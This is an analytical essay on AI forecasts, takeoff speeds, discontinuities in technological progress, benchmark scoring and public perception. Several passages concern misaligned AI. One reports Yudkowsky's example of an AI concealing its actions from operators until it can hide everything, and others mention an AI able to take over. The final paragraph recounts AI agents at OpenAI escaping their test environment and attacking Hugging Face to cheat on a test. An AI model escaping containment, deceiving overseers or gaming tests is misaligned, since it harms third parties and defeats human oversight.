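Large surveys give even later dates. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts and a group of "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records, when AGI would arrive. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considers 80% likely. An expert who held both median views would therefore give AGI only a 40% chance of arriving by 2050. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its experts are substantially underestimating progress.

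The median forecast in AI Impacts' survey of AI researchers is 2042. In July 2026, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system.

| Forecast | Milestone | Date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | SAR | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
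| Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence | One in three within a year | Development does not slow |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | A target, not a forecast |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 | None |
| Patel, November 2026 | As good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 | A single date with no probability |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 | None |
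| Alexander, 2026 | Able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 50% by 2034 | Counts ability, not use |
| AI Impacts | Better and cheaper than people at every task | 2042 | Science continues without major disruption |
| Forecasting Research Institute superforecasters, spring 2026 | Better than nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical job | 2047 | Arrives before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | Better than nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical job | 2050 | Arrives before 2100 |

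Some critics reject the methods behind the early dates. Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, said in September 2026 that large language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence. He has long argued that a system trained mainly on text lacks a working model of the physical world and can't plan well. Even if he is right, a SAR could arrive sooner than he expects, because it needs far less knowledge of the physical world than a general human-level AI does. It could then search for the different architecture that LeCun thinks is necessary.

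Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, called *AI 2027* a work of fiction, according to Antena 3. In September 2026 he disputed that GPT-6 Astra was AGI. He has long objected that neural networks fail unpredictably on cases unlike their training data. Malcolm Murray, an author of the International AI Safety Report, said in early 2026 that many people had moved their forecasts later over the previous year as they realised how uneven AI's abilities were. He also said that the real world's inertia would delay any complete change in society.

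Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI is a "normal technology", disagree with other forecasters mostly about what happens after a milestone. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan says people should take recursive self-improvement seriously, and that his framework holds only until a discontinuity of that kind. But he thinks no milestone a company could reach in its laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work.

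This objection is compatible with an early date for superhuman AI. Alexander separately estimates a "diffusion gap", the time between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and actually doing half of them, and gives it a 50% chance of lasting less than ten years. Adding ten years to his median of 2034 puts widespread replacement at roughly 2044, which is much closer than 2034 to what Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

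Naam gives no date for superintelligence. He argues that the research loop is still too weak to sustain itself and that models do much worse on real research than on benchmarks. But doubting an explosion doesn't necessarily mean expecting superhuman AI much later. Noah Smith, introducing Naam's September essay on his own blog, says he is agnostic about an explosion but expects the AI of 2040 to "look godlike" either way.

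### Why the dates differ so much

The two Metaculus forecasts show how much definitions matter. They come from the same day and from groups of similar size, but differ by more than four years. The later milestone is much more demanding. Among other things, the AI must be able to use a robot to assemble a model car, which would do little to help a SAR or a system that replaces office workers.

Forecasts also go out of date quickly. Between December 2025 and August 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AC about two years earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel before the autumn's mathematical results and METR's report, so its members might give earlier dates now. The institute's demanding definition probably accounts for some of the remaining gap, since an AI could be superhuman at research and still fall short in one of the many occupations on the list.

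Forecasters disagree even when they use the same definitions and make their forecasts at the same time. In August, Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland used the same model for the same milestone under the same conditions, and their medians ranged from November 2027 to January 2030. They gave different answers to questions that nobody can settle yet, such as how much AI helps programmers.

The early forecasts usually assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. The AI Futures Project's documentation used to imply that its dates allowed for slowdowns, but some of its forecasters assumed there would be none. Since August, all its forecasts have assumed that AI companies go as fast as technically feasible. Metaculus asks when something will actually happen, so its forecasters have to allow for regulation, wars and voluntary pauses.

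Suppose a SAR has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 if there is no slowdown, and there is a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to push it into 2028 or later. The overall chance for 2027 is then 42%. Two people who agree on all of this could still give different forecasts for 2027, because the 60% figure assumes no slowdown and the 42% figure accounts for the chance of one.

A slowdown is a real possibility. Amodei called for one in September 2026. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, did not. Christiano and the AI Futures Project publish early dates partly to persuade people to slow down. If they succeed, 2027 could pass without a SAR, and nobody would know whether one would have arrived without the slowdown.

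### How long from human level to superintelligence

Even if AI matches human researchers early, it may not become superintelligent soon afterwards. It could match them in 2027 and take another decade to become superintelligent, or match them in 2040 and take six months. Few forecasters estimate the length of this transition separately, and those who do measure it from different starting points.

| Forecast | Starting point | Time to superintelligence |
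|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | AI that can do every human job | Within a year |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Human level | Six to nine months |
| AI Futures Model, December 2025 | AC | About three years |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI that improves AI in a self-reinforcing loop | Months |

Davidson's figure, from Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, is for "significantly superhuman" AI. He expected that, before this stage, AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs (weighted by economic value) to being able to do all of them. Christiano's figure comes from HeadTopics' *「1年以内に超知能誕生の確率は3分の1」 OpenAI財団理事が開発の一時停止を提言* (2026). He has also said that ten years of AI progress could happen in one year.

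The three years in the December model start when AI can do all the coding but not yet the rest of the research, so the forecast differs less from *AI 2027* than it seems to. In August 2026 the project lengthened the period somewhat. The earlier version of its model assumed that software improvements take effect immediately, while the new one simulates the training run needed to apply them.

The forecasters then adjusted the results by judgement. Lifland shortened the period because AI could also speed up the design and production of chips, which the model leaves out. Halstead did the same by setting a maximum on the time from AC to TED-AI, chosen at random in each simulation from two years, five years, ten years and no limit. In a quarter of the simulations he also set a minimum of six months, in case research involves unavoidable delays that nobody has thought of.

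The November forecasts imply a short gap between SAR and TED-AI. If a forecaster puts a 70% chance on a SAR in 2027 and a 50% chance on TED-AI by the end of that year, then TED-AI follows by year's end in about five of every seven cases where a SAR arrives. In many of those cases, the gap would be a few months at most. Mowshowitz also expects a SAR to lead quickly to TED-AI or superintelligence.

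In October, Patel thought AI would match people across all cognitive work in a couple of years. In November, he predicted that it would equal the best experts in every field by 2030. Together, these forecasts suggest a gap of a year or two between the two milestones. Most forecasters define superintelligence as more than equalling the best experts.

OpenAI's target and the survey and Metaculus dates above each concern a single milestone, so they can't be used to estimate the length of this period. Naam expects progress to remain very fast compared with other technologies, but without a sudden explosion. Alexander declines to give a figure, and calls the speed of recursive self-improvement one of the biggest blank spots in his thinking. Human researchers have always been scarce, so nobody has seen how fast AI improves when there is far more research talent than computing power to test its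 ideas. He thinks progress could then fizzle out completely or "go vertical".

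## What would count as a discontinuity

People who predict that AI will improve "suddenly" may mean any of four things:

| Meaning | What happens | A case |
|---|---|---|
| A jump on a measure | One step brings many years of progress at the earlier rate | The first nuclear weapons did the work of about 4,500 times their weight in TNT, while the best earlier explosives managed about twice theirs |
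| A lasting rise in the rate of progress | The trend becomes steeper and stays steeper | After the printing press, Western Europe's output of books doubled every 43 years instead of every 104 |
| A short takeoff | AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence in little time | In Go alone, AlphaGo Zero went from random moves to superhuman play in 36 hours |
| A threshold in effects | A small gain in ability makes something newly possible | Once aeroplanes could fly about 1,600 miles, they could cross the Atlantic |

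Each can happen without the others. AlphaGo Zero improved quickly, but its learning curve was smooth. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, yet it started no new trend, and shipbuilders apparently took forty years to build a larger one. Astral Codex Ten compares fast, smooth progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though each point is only slightly higher than the point a millimetre away.

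### Years of progress gained in one step

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last updated substantially in 2020, has the most exact definition of a jump. It measures how far ahead of schedule an advance arrived:

size of jump = (gain since the last data point ÷ earlier yearly gain) − years since that data point

Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and an invention now takes it to 800. The gain of 200 equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Only five years have passed, so the measure is 95 years ahead of the old trend. AI Impacts counts a jump of more than ten years as a discontinuity and one of more than 100 years as a large discontinuity. It calls a discontinuity "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly departs from it.

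The group studied 38 trends, and 20 of them had at least one discontinuity. Twelve had a large, robust one. Ten events caused all of the large, robust jumps, including these six:

| Event | Measure | Size of jump |
|---|---|---|
| *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Ship size | About 400 years |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 years |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Height reached by a man-made object | 227 years |
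| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 years |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy released per weight of explosive | About 7,000 years |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material conducts electricity without resistance | 140 years |

AI Impacts chose trends because they looked likely to contain jumps, so the share of them with a large jump is at best an upper limit for technology in general. Even in these trends, large robust jumps accounted for only about 14% of total progress on average.

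The size of a jump also depends heavily on what one measures, as several cases in *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) show. The 1858 telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons were not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same effect. The 400-year figure for the *Great Eastern* is based on the assumption that ships had been growing linearly or exponentially. But the size of British warships had been following a hyperbola, and measured against that curve the jump shrinks to 11 or 13 years.

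Transatlantic flight shows how a threshold can turn steady progress into a jump. The Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average speed that ocean liners reached in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend. But aeroplanes took another 16 years to gain the range they needed, and they kept getting faster in the meantime. The first to cross non-stop was about four times as fast as the best liner.

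Jumps often come with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their growth rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace cautions that this was a quick observation. If the pattern holds for AI, a jump would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

The study's two AI trends contained no discontinuities. Chess programs improved so smoothly that a 2008 rating four years ahead of the trend stood out. AlexNet, the neural network that transformed image recognition in 2012, was only a few years ahead of its trend. In a separate assessment, *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts was not convinced by any argument that AI is more likely than other technologies to make a large jump, though it considers the question open.

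A ten-year minimum is hard to apply to a field that now moves so quickly, and for AI it makes more sense to measure jumps in months of progress. If METR's time horizon doubles every four months, ten years of progress is 30 doublings. To meet the minimum, a model with a horizon of one working week would have to be followed by one with a horizon of about 21 million working years. A release that brought two years of progress at once would fall far short of the minimum but raise the horizon 64-fold.

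### When a takeoff counts as slow

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, as AI Impacts summarises it, classifies takeoffs by length. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

In 2018 Paul Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, compared with the 3–4% Christiano cited in 2021. So even his "slow" takeoff would be far faster than any growth the world economy has known, and it could count as moderate by Bostrom's definition.

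Smooth progress in AI can still fail Christiano's test. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* points out that AI may have little effect on total output until it is close to transforming the economy. Suppose AI makes up 1% of the economy and the rest grows by 3% a year. If the AI part triples every year, total growth is 5% in the first year, 9% in the second, 19% in the third and 42% in the fourth. Output doubles over four years shortly before it first doubles within one year, so the takeoff barely counts as slow. If the AI part grows tenfold every year instead, total growth is 12% in the first year and 83% in the second. Output then doubles within a year before any four-year doubling, so the takeoff counts as fast even though the AI part grew at a constant rate.

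### Christiano's case for smooth progress and Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated all this in a long online exchange. Christiano's argument has four main premises:

1. Before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly less capable one.
2. The slightly less capable AI will have almost as large an effect on the world.
3. Many well-funded developers will be competing by then, and they will already have made the easy improvements.
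4. AI will be moderately good at speeding up AI research before it is extremely good at it.

Yudkowsky accepts that a weaker AI will come before a stronger one, but says the gap could be only hours. Similarly, the first nuclear reactor was close to sustaining a chain reaction an hour before it could.

He mainly attacks the second premise. A design that contains 95% of the necessary technology may have far less than 95% of the effect, possibly not even 10%. His favourite example is the chimpanzee, which has nearly all of the human brain's machinery but no science or industry. Thresholds in the outside world can have a similar effect. An AI that could hide only 95% of what it did from its operators might do nothing suspicious, because they would catch it, but it might act as soon as it could hide everything.

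Christiano answers that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness. AI developers do try to make their systems useful, so if general intelligence is very valuable, they will accept a crude and expensive form of it early and then improve it. Yudkowsky replies that a fairly small change to an ape's brain produced the ability to make everything from stone tools to nuclear reactors, so AI developers might also find a small change with very wide effects.

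This leads them to disagree about competition. Yudkowsky suggests that a powerful AI might start working only after somebody finds a missing ingredient, just as some neural networks train properly only with a technique called batch normalization. Christiano agrees that this happens constantly to individual projects, but doubts that it happens at the front of the field, where many capable teams have already tried the obvious ideas. A team that finds a missing ingredient late usually just catches up.

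They also read the history of Go differently. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo broke the trend with only a small amount of new technology. Christiano thought the jump happened because a large laboratory entered a contest that individual programmers had been leading, and that it was worth only a few years of progress. He expected far more investment in AI by the time it became dangerous, which would leave no room for a jump like this.

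Yudkowsky replies that heavy spending on a field doesn't mean anyone is spending on the right part of it. People had invested a great deal in transport by 1903, but little of that money went into machines like the Wright brothers'. Similarly, somebody could spend $1 billion on the crucial approach to AI before anybody else had spent $100 million on it.

Reasoning models give each of them some support. Epoch AI found a one-off jump when these models arrived, which could have come from a missing ingredient, but several related changes came within a few months, so no single one clearly explains the jump. Other companies also built reasoning models soon after OpenAI did, as Christiano's view of competition would suggest.

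Yudkowsky again uses the nuclear reactor as an analogy for research that speeds itself up. A chain reaction dies out if each neutron leads to an average of 0.999 new ones, and grows if the average is 1.001. After 10,000 generations, a single starting neutron has led to an average of less than 0.0001 neutrons in the first case and about 22,000 in the second.

In a nuclear chain reaction, a generation of neutrons lasts a tiny fraction of a second, while a generation of AI takes months. A growth factor of 1.001 per generation adds only 1% after ten generations. Crossing the threshold of 1 matters in the long run, but nobody would notice it happening unless the factor rose well above 1 or the generations became very short.

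Christiano expects the change to be visible earlier. In his view, AI will at some point double the speed of AI research as a whole, then double it again perhaps six months later, and again three months after that. AI would overtake people as the main source of progress when it was working at about their speed, rather than after it had become thousands of times faster. He concedes that this would not hold if people refused to use AI for research, or were unable to, and then all started at once.

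### What each of them expected to see

In 2021 Christiano made more definite predictions than Yudkowsky, who thought his own view supported more predictions about what happens after AI surpasses people than about the years before.

| | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Coding assistants | Steady improvement, with income starting below $10 million a year and then doubling yearly | Little change for five years or a massive leap within two, neither of which would surprise him much |
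| A gold medal for AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025 | Less than 8% likely | More than 16% likely |
| World economy | Very likely to grow by 10% in some year before any AI catastrophe | Probably stays on its usual path until AI is powerful enough to ignore regulation |
| The first AI able to take over | Earlier systems could do nearly the same things, only more slowly | Possibly a prototype with no similar, profitable predecessor |

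Christiano was right that coding assistants would improve through many versions, but he badly underestimated the pace. If income had started at $10 million in 2021 and doubled every year, it would have reached $320 million by 2026. Claude Code's income was $2.5 billion a year, almost eight times as much.

Revenue at the leading AI companies has accelerated without one obvious jump. Todd calculates that it grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in early 2026, excluding Google's Gemini. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth rose as Anthropic's share of revenue increased. Christiano had allowed for a new competitor that improves faster than the leader and overtakes it.

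Yudkowsky's forecast about mathematics was better than Christiano's. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records the probability each gave to AI reaching a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI systems did so in July 2025. If Christiano's probability was exactly 8% and Yudkowsky's exactly 16%, the result doubles the odds in Yudkowsky's favour, so someone who had trusted both equally should now give Yudkowsky's view a weight of two-thirds.

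But the bet was about when AI would achieve something, and a fast, smooth trend could produce that achievement by then as easily as a jump could. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that AI systems were already at about this level. In May, Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Think could solve a "medium-hard" problem from the American olympiad, and older models had come close. The new models failed to solve the hardest olympiad problem, but that failure ruled out only extremely rapid progress.

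METR found that AI has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 or 1.8 times as fast. If correct, this is close to the early doubling of research speed that Christiano described, but it doesn't rule out a larger jump later. Yudkowsky also expected useful precursors, and complained that people would take each one as evidence against him.

Christiano now thinks superintelligence could be built within a year. If it transformed the economy soon afterwards, the takeoff would probably be fast by his own 2018 economic definition. Suppose world output first doubled within a single year during 2028. For the takeoff to count as slow, output would also have had to double between the start of 2024 and the end of 2027, and by late 2026 growth had been nowhere near the necessary 19% a year. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three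 chance.

### One model, two sizes of jump

Someone looking for a jump in 2026 would probably choose ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games that a model has to work out without instructions. People can solve all of them. When ARC Prize released the test in March, the best AI score was 0.5%, according to the revised version of its *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

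These figures are comparable because ARC Prize used its standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. The same model scored 99.9% on the same day with a different harness, which used memory-management features designed by OpenAI. The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% comes from the harness, so it is not evidence of how fast models improved.

The same release looks much less sudden on the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-6 Astra scored two to five points above the earlier leaders, which is seven weeks to four months of progress at the usual rate of about 15 points a year.

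It is unclear whether GPT-6 Astra was a jump even on ARC-AGI-3. The best score rose by about 7 percentage points a month from March to July, and by about 24 a month from July to September. By AI Impacts' method, Astra arrived about three months ahead of the trend, but that trend has only two earlier points, so the jump would not count as robust.

The acceleration disappears when the scores are converted to odds. A score of 0.5% is odds of about 1 to 200, 30.2% is a little under 1 to 2, and 62.7% is nearly 2 to 1. The odds for the best score roughly tripled each month in both periods. Odds suit benchmarks because going from 0.5% to 5% may take as much improvement as going from 50% to over 90%. Three scores are too few to establish whether that was true here.

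Each benchmark also measures only part of the range of ability. A model can improve for years while its score on a much too hard test stays near zero. If scores on a new test stay near zero and then rise to near the maximum within months, the main reason may be that models have reached the range of ability the test can measure. ARC Prize designed its games to be new to AI systems, so the rise in scores on them is good evidence that models got better at something they had been very bad at, but weaker evidence that their abilities as a whole jumped.

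Whether a model looks like a discontinuity depends on which models it is compared with, as well as on the test. Todd found that Claude Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's version of the index, but was roughly on trend on Epoch AI's. A reader pointed out that both results came from the same Anthropic data, converted in the second case to Epoch AI's scale so that the model could be compared with those from OpenAI and Google. The model could therefore look like a jump relative to Anthropic's earlier models while being roughly on trend for the industry.

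### How pass-or-fail scoring creates jumps

The way a test is scored can make steady improvement look abrupt. Suppose a model has to give a ten-digit answer and has the same chance of getting each digit right, independently of the others. If it gets credit only if every digit is right, its success rate is the chance per digit raised to the tenth power.

| Right digits | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 99% |
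|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 0.1% | 0.6% | 3% | 11% | 35% | 90% |

Accuracy per digit rises steadily across the table, but anyone who saw only the bottom row would conclude that the model learned almost nothing for a long time and then suddenly mastered arithmetic.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this argument in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). Other researchers had reported "emergent abilities", meaning tasks that smaller models almost always failed and larger ones could suddenly do. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3 models' arithmetic by counting how many parts of each answer were wrong, most of the abruptness disappeared. They also found that over 92% of the apparent emergent abilities on a large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, one requiring an exact match and the other giving credit only when the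 model ranked the correct choice highest.

Two later replies limit this argument. Jason Wei, who led the earlier work on emergent abilities, objected that people often want an exact answer. A sum with nine correct digits out of ten is still wrong. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On some tasks, performance was no better than guessing until prediction reached a certain quality, and then it began to rise. This happened even with scores that gave partial credit, so the scoring rule cannot explain every abrupt gain.

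Finer scoring is most useful for prediction. If developers had tracked the share of correct digits in the arithmetic example, they could have predicted the rise in correct answers while the model was still failing almost every problem. But gradual improvement can still have sudden effects. A slightly more reliable model could suddenly complete the 1,000-step proof, and a program that gets 95% of the way into a protected system can't steal any data until it improves enough to get all the way in.

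## Whether people living through it would notice

A takeoff could be fast by every definition and still seem ordinary to the people in it. Sam Altman made the best-known case for this in June 2025, in an essay on his personal blog called *The Gentle Singularity*. The "singularity" is a supposed point at which machine intelligence overtakes people and technology changes too quickly to predict. Altman wrote that the takeoff had already started and that living through it would probably feel "impressive but manageable". His argument has four premises:

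1. Each step is small. The singularity happens bit by bit, along "one smooth curve".
2. People compare each step with the recent past. Once AI can write a beautiful paragraph, they start asking when it will write a beautiful novel.
3. Daily life changes more slowly than AI does. In the 2030s people will still love their families, play games and swim in lakes.
4. The steps come slowly enough to absorb. Altman expects progress to keep accelerating, but he thinks people can adapt to almost anything.

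Altman runs a company that sells AI, and he was writing for a worried public. James Pethokoukis, in *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* (fasterplease), reads the essay partly as an attempt to calm people down, and points to a Pew survey in which 17% of Americans viewed AI positively, compared with 56% of experts. Altman's premises could still be true, and there is evidence on each of them.

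### Two observers of one curve

The first two premises work together. Suppose the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by 15 points a year and a new model takes the lead every seven weeks. One person tries each new top model, and another tries the best model once every two years.

| | Tries every new leader | Looks every two years |
|---|---|---|
| Gain since the last look | About 2 points | 30 points |
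| Growth in the length of task the AI can do | 1.3 times | 64 times |
| Success on a task the previous model managed half the time | 57% | 98% |

The second row is based on the time horizon doubling with every five index points, a rule of thumb reported by Naam. The third row enters that growth into METR's success curve, with *s* set to 1.

If the first person gives ten such tasks to the old model and ten to the new one, the new model will do no better almost half the time. After two years, this person has tried about fifteen new models, with a total improvement of 30 points, and may not have been impressed by any of them. The second person gets the same 30-point improvement from a single new model and can hardly miss it.

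Altman also writes that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". For example, if ability doubles every year and stands at 1 today, it was 1/32 five years ago and will be 32 in five years. It gained slightly less than 1 over the past five years and will gain 31 over the next five. The same calculation in ten years will again show a future gain 32 times the past one. A recent past that looks flat is therefore no evidence that the next few years will bring little change.

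### The muted welcome for GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. It scored 24 points higher than GPT-4 on the index but only 2 points higher than o3-pro, which OpenAI had released eight weeks earlier. Epoch AI compared benchmark scores at the time and judged that GPT-5 was a major leap over GPT-4, just as GPT-4 had been over GPT-3.

Many people were disappointed anyway. Some commentators took the release as a sign that progress was stalling, and Cal Newport asked in the *New Yorker* whether AI might not get much better than this. Users complained that OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o, an older model whose warmer manner they preferred, and the company restored it for paying customers within days.

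This is roughly what the second premise predicts, since critics compared GPT-5 with the models of that spring rather than with GPT-4. But the test is messy because OpenAI had raised very high expectations, and Altman said a launch-day fault in the software that chooses a model for each question had made GPT-5 seem much less capable than it was.

The small step also can't explain most users' reaction, because most had never tried o3 or o3-pro. Altman said a few days after the launch that the share of free users using a reasoning model on a given day had risen from less than 1% before GPT-5 to 7%. People who moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5's reasoning mode got an improvement much larger than 2 points. But the great majority of free users still weren't using that mode, so they had little chance to notice what the new model could do.

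### How quickly people's idea of normal moves

Research on other kinds of change can suggest how people might adjust, though only by analogy. Moore and colleagues (2019) searched more than two billion Twitter posts by Americans for remarks about the weather. People remarked on unusual temperatures at first, but did so less as those temperatures recurred year after year. Their idea of normal weather seemed to come from the previous two to eight years. The unusual temperatures continued to make the general tone of their posts more negative, even after they remarked on them less.

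If people adjusted to AI that slowly, they would find the Riemann proof astonishing, because in November 2026 they would still be comparing it with the world of five years earlier, before ChatGPT. The second premise requires people's sense of what is normal to change much faster. GPT-5's reception suggests that it changes within months for people who follow AI closely.

People who judge AI against what they are used to would notice acceleration more easily than steady progress. Suppose a person's idea of normal is the average of what the best AI could do over the past two years. If AI improves by 15 points a year, today's best model is always 15 points above normal, so each year feels about as surprising as the last. If progress speeds up to 29 points a year, the recent rate at Anthropic, the gap widens to 29 points over the next two years. That person should notice the change, provided they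 can use the models that are improving so quickly.

People also tend to underestimate exponential growth when they look ahead. Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) showed people a series of rapidly growing numbers and asked them to extend it by intuition. Often, two-thirds of the answers were less than a tenth of the correct value. Instructions about exponential growth didn't help, and neither did showing people more points from the series in a later experiment by Wagenaar and Timmers (1978).

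This second bias works against Altman's conclusion. Someone who sees AI's time horizon grow from one hour to two in four months, and expects another hour every four months, will predict seven hours at the end of two years. If the horizon keeps doubling every four months, it will reach 64 hours. Smooth progress can surprise this person repeatedly. The comparison is loose because the people in these experiments were shown the numbers, whereas most people have never seen a chart of AI progress.

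### Ordinary life while AI improves

The third premise has held up well so far. In February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 51% of American adults did not use chatbots. Another 24% used them daily, including 4% who used them almost constantly. Pethokoukis is sympathetic to the "gentle" view for a related reason, that important technologies have usually taken a long time to get from the laboratory to the market and raise productivity.

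In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, his reply to Altman, Mowshowitz objects that this calm is what one would see early in an exponential process. He argues that being close to building superintelligence doesn't make the world look strange the way building it would.

Mowshowitz wrote in his newsletter in late November 2026 that purchases made by AI agents on people's behalf had grown 80-fold in three months, but from such a tiny base that they did not yet affect the economy. Suppose they had started at one purchase in 100,000. Three months later they would be one in 1,250, which hardly any shopper would notice. After another three months at the same pace they would be one in 16, leaving too few other purchases for another 80-fold increase. Growth would very probably slow before then, but most people would still go from not noticing agents to seeing them everywhere within a few months.

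Mowshowitz also thinks Altman sets the bar for "not wildly different" far too low. People loved their families and swam in lakes three thousand years ago, so a world where they still do could differ from ours in almost every other way. Altman's examples of what would stay the same don't settle whether people would notice what changed.

A software intelligence explosion could go unnoticed for a time, even if it were very fast, partly because it would take place in data centres. Until AI companies used or sold the results, the streets outside would look the same whether research was going at its usual speed or ten times faster.

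### Steps that come too fast to absorb

AI already changes faster than some people can plan for. A student who started a four-year degree in autumn 2022 chose a subject when the best-known models could handle tasks that take a person about half a minute. By the student's final winter, that figure had risen to about 12 hours.

Altman's own essay makes the fourth premise hard to defend, because he imagines AI doing a decade's worth of research in a year, or even a month. Past a certain speed, releases can't both be small steps and leave people time to adjust. If research ran ten times as fast and companies still released a new leader every seven weeks, each release would gain 20 points instead of 2, almost as much as separated GPT-5 from GPT-4. To keep the steps at 2 points, companies would have to release a new leader every five days. With a decade of research in a month, it would be one every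 ten hours, which is too little time for anyone to test a model, let alone get used to it.

Altman cites the industrial revolution as a precedent, since people found new jobs afterward, but that took generations. Mowshowitz adds that people can't adapt to everything, however much time they have. He compares some changes to decapitation, and says adapting won't let people compete with something sufficiently more capable than they are. In chess, a person working with a computer could for a while beat a computer alone, but eventually the person stopped adding anything.

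He also doubts that people had adapted even to the AI of 2025. He thinks they mostly ignored it because they were busy, picking up a few easy uses without noticing how much more they could do with it. He included himself, since he hadn't found time to work out everything o3 could do. This matters for Altman's case because people who have adapted to AI are better prepared for the next model than people who have ignored it, though both may say they are used to it.

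### Small releases as a policy

OpenAI has tried to keep the steps between its releases small. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), Altman argued that a gradual transition to AGI is better than a sudden one because it gives people and institutions time to understand the technology, adapt the economy and write regulations. OpenAI therefore releases imperfect systems and learns from how people use them. In 2024, Altman told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AI and surprise don't go together, and that OpenAI might need to release models in even smaller steps.

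By this standard, the weak reaction to GPT-5 was partly a success. If OpenAI had released nothing after GPT-4, the public would have seen all 24 points in one day. But frequent releases also remove the shock that might lead people to use the extra time. In August 2025, some news readers concluded that AI had stalled when it was improving at about its usual rate.

The policy also works only if companies release what they have. OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts came from a model it had not released, and Alpöge used an internal version of Claude. If Anthropic kept its best models private for a year while they improved by 29 points, and then released one, the public would see in one day as much progress as the industry usually makes in nearly two years.

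Companies have good reasons to hold models back, such as the fear that criminals will use them for hacking. Those reasons get stronger as models become more dangerous, so it may be hardest to keep the steps between releases small just when people most need time to adjust.

### The missing fire alarm

In his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky argued against expecting some dramatic event to get everyone's attention. He begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where people were filling in forms. Of those who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it.

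Yudkowsky argued that people who see smoke already have evidence of a fire but lack assurance that others won't think them foolish for getting up. A fire alarm provides that assurance because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it too. He claimed that no event before AGI would do the same. Experts would keep disagreeing about how far off AGI was, and anyone who reacted strongly to a new result would risk looking silly. He noted that two years before Wilbur Wright helped achieve powered flight, Wright had thought it was fifty years away.

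Katja Grace of AI Impacts replied in 2021 that people often act on a danger without a single agreed signal. Evidence builds up, they talk to one another, and some begin to act.

The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 might have served as an alarm. AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke out of their closed environment, got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on the test. News stories at first described a single agent, but in August METR reported that about 700 had taken part.

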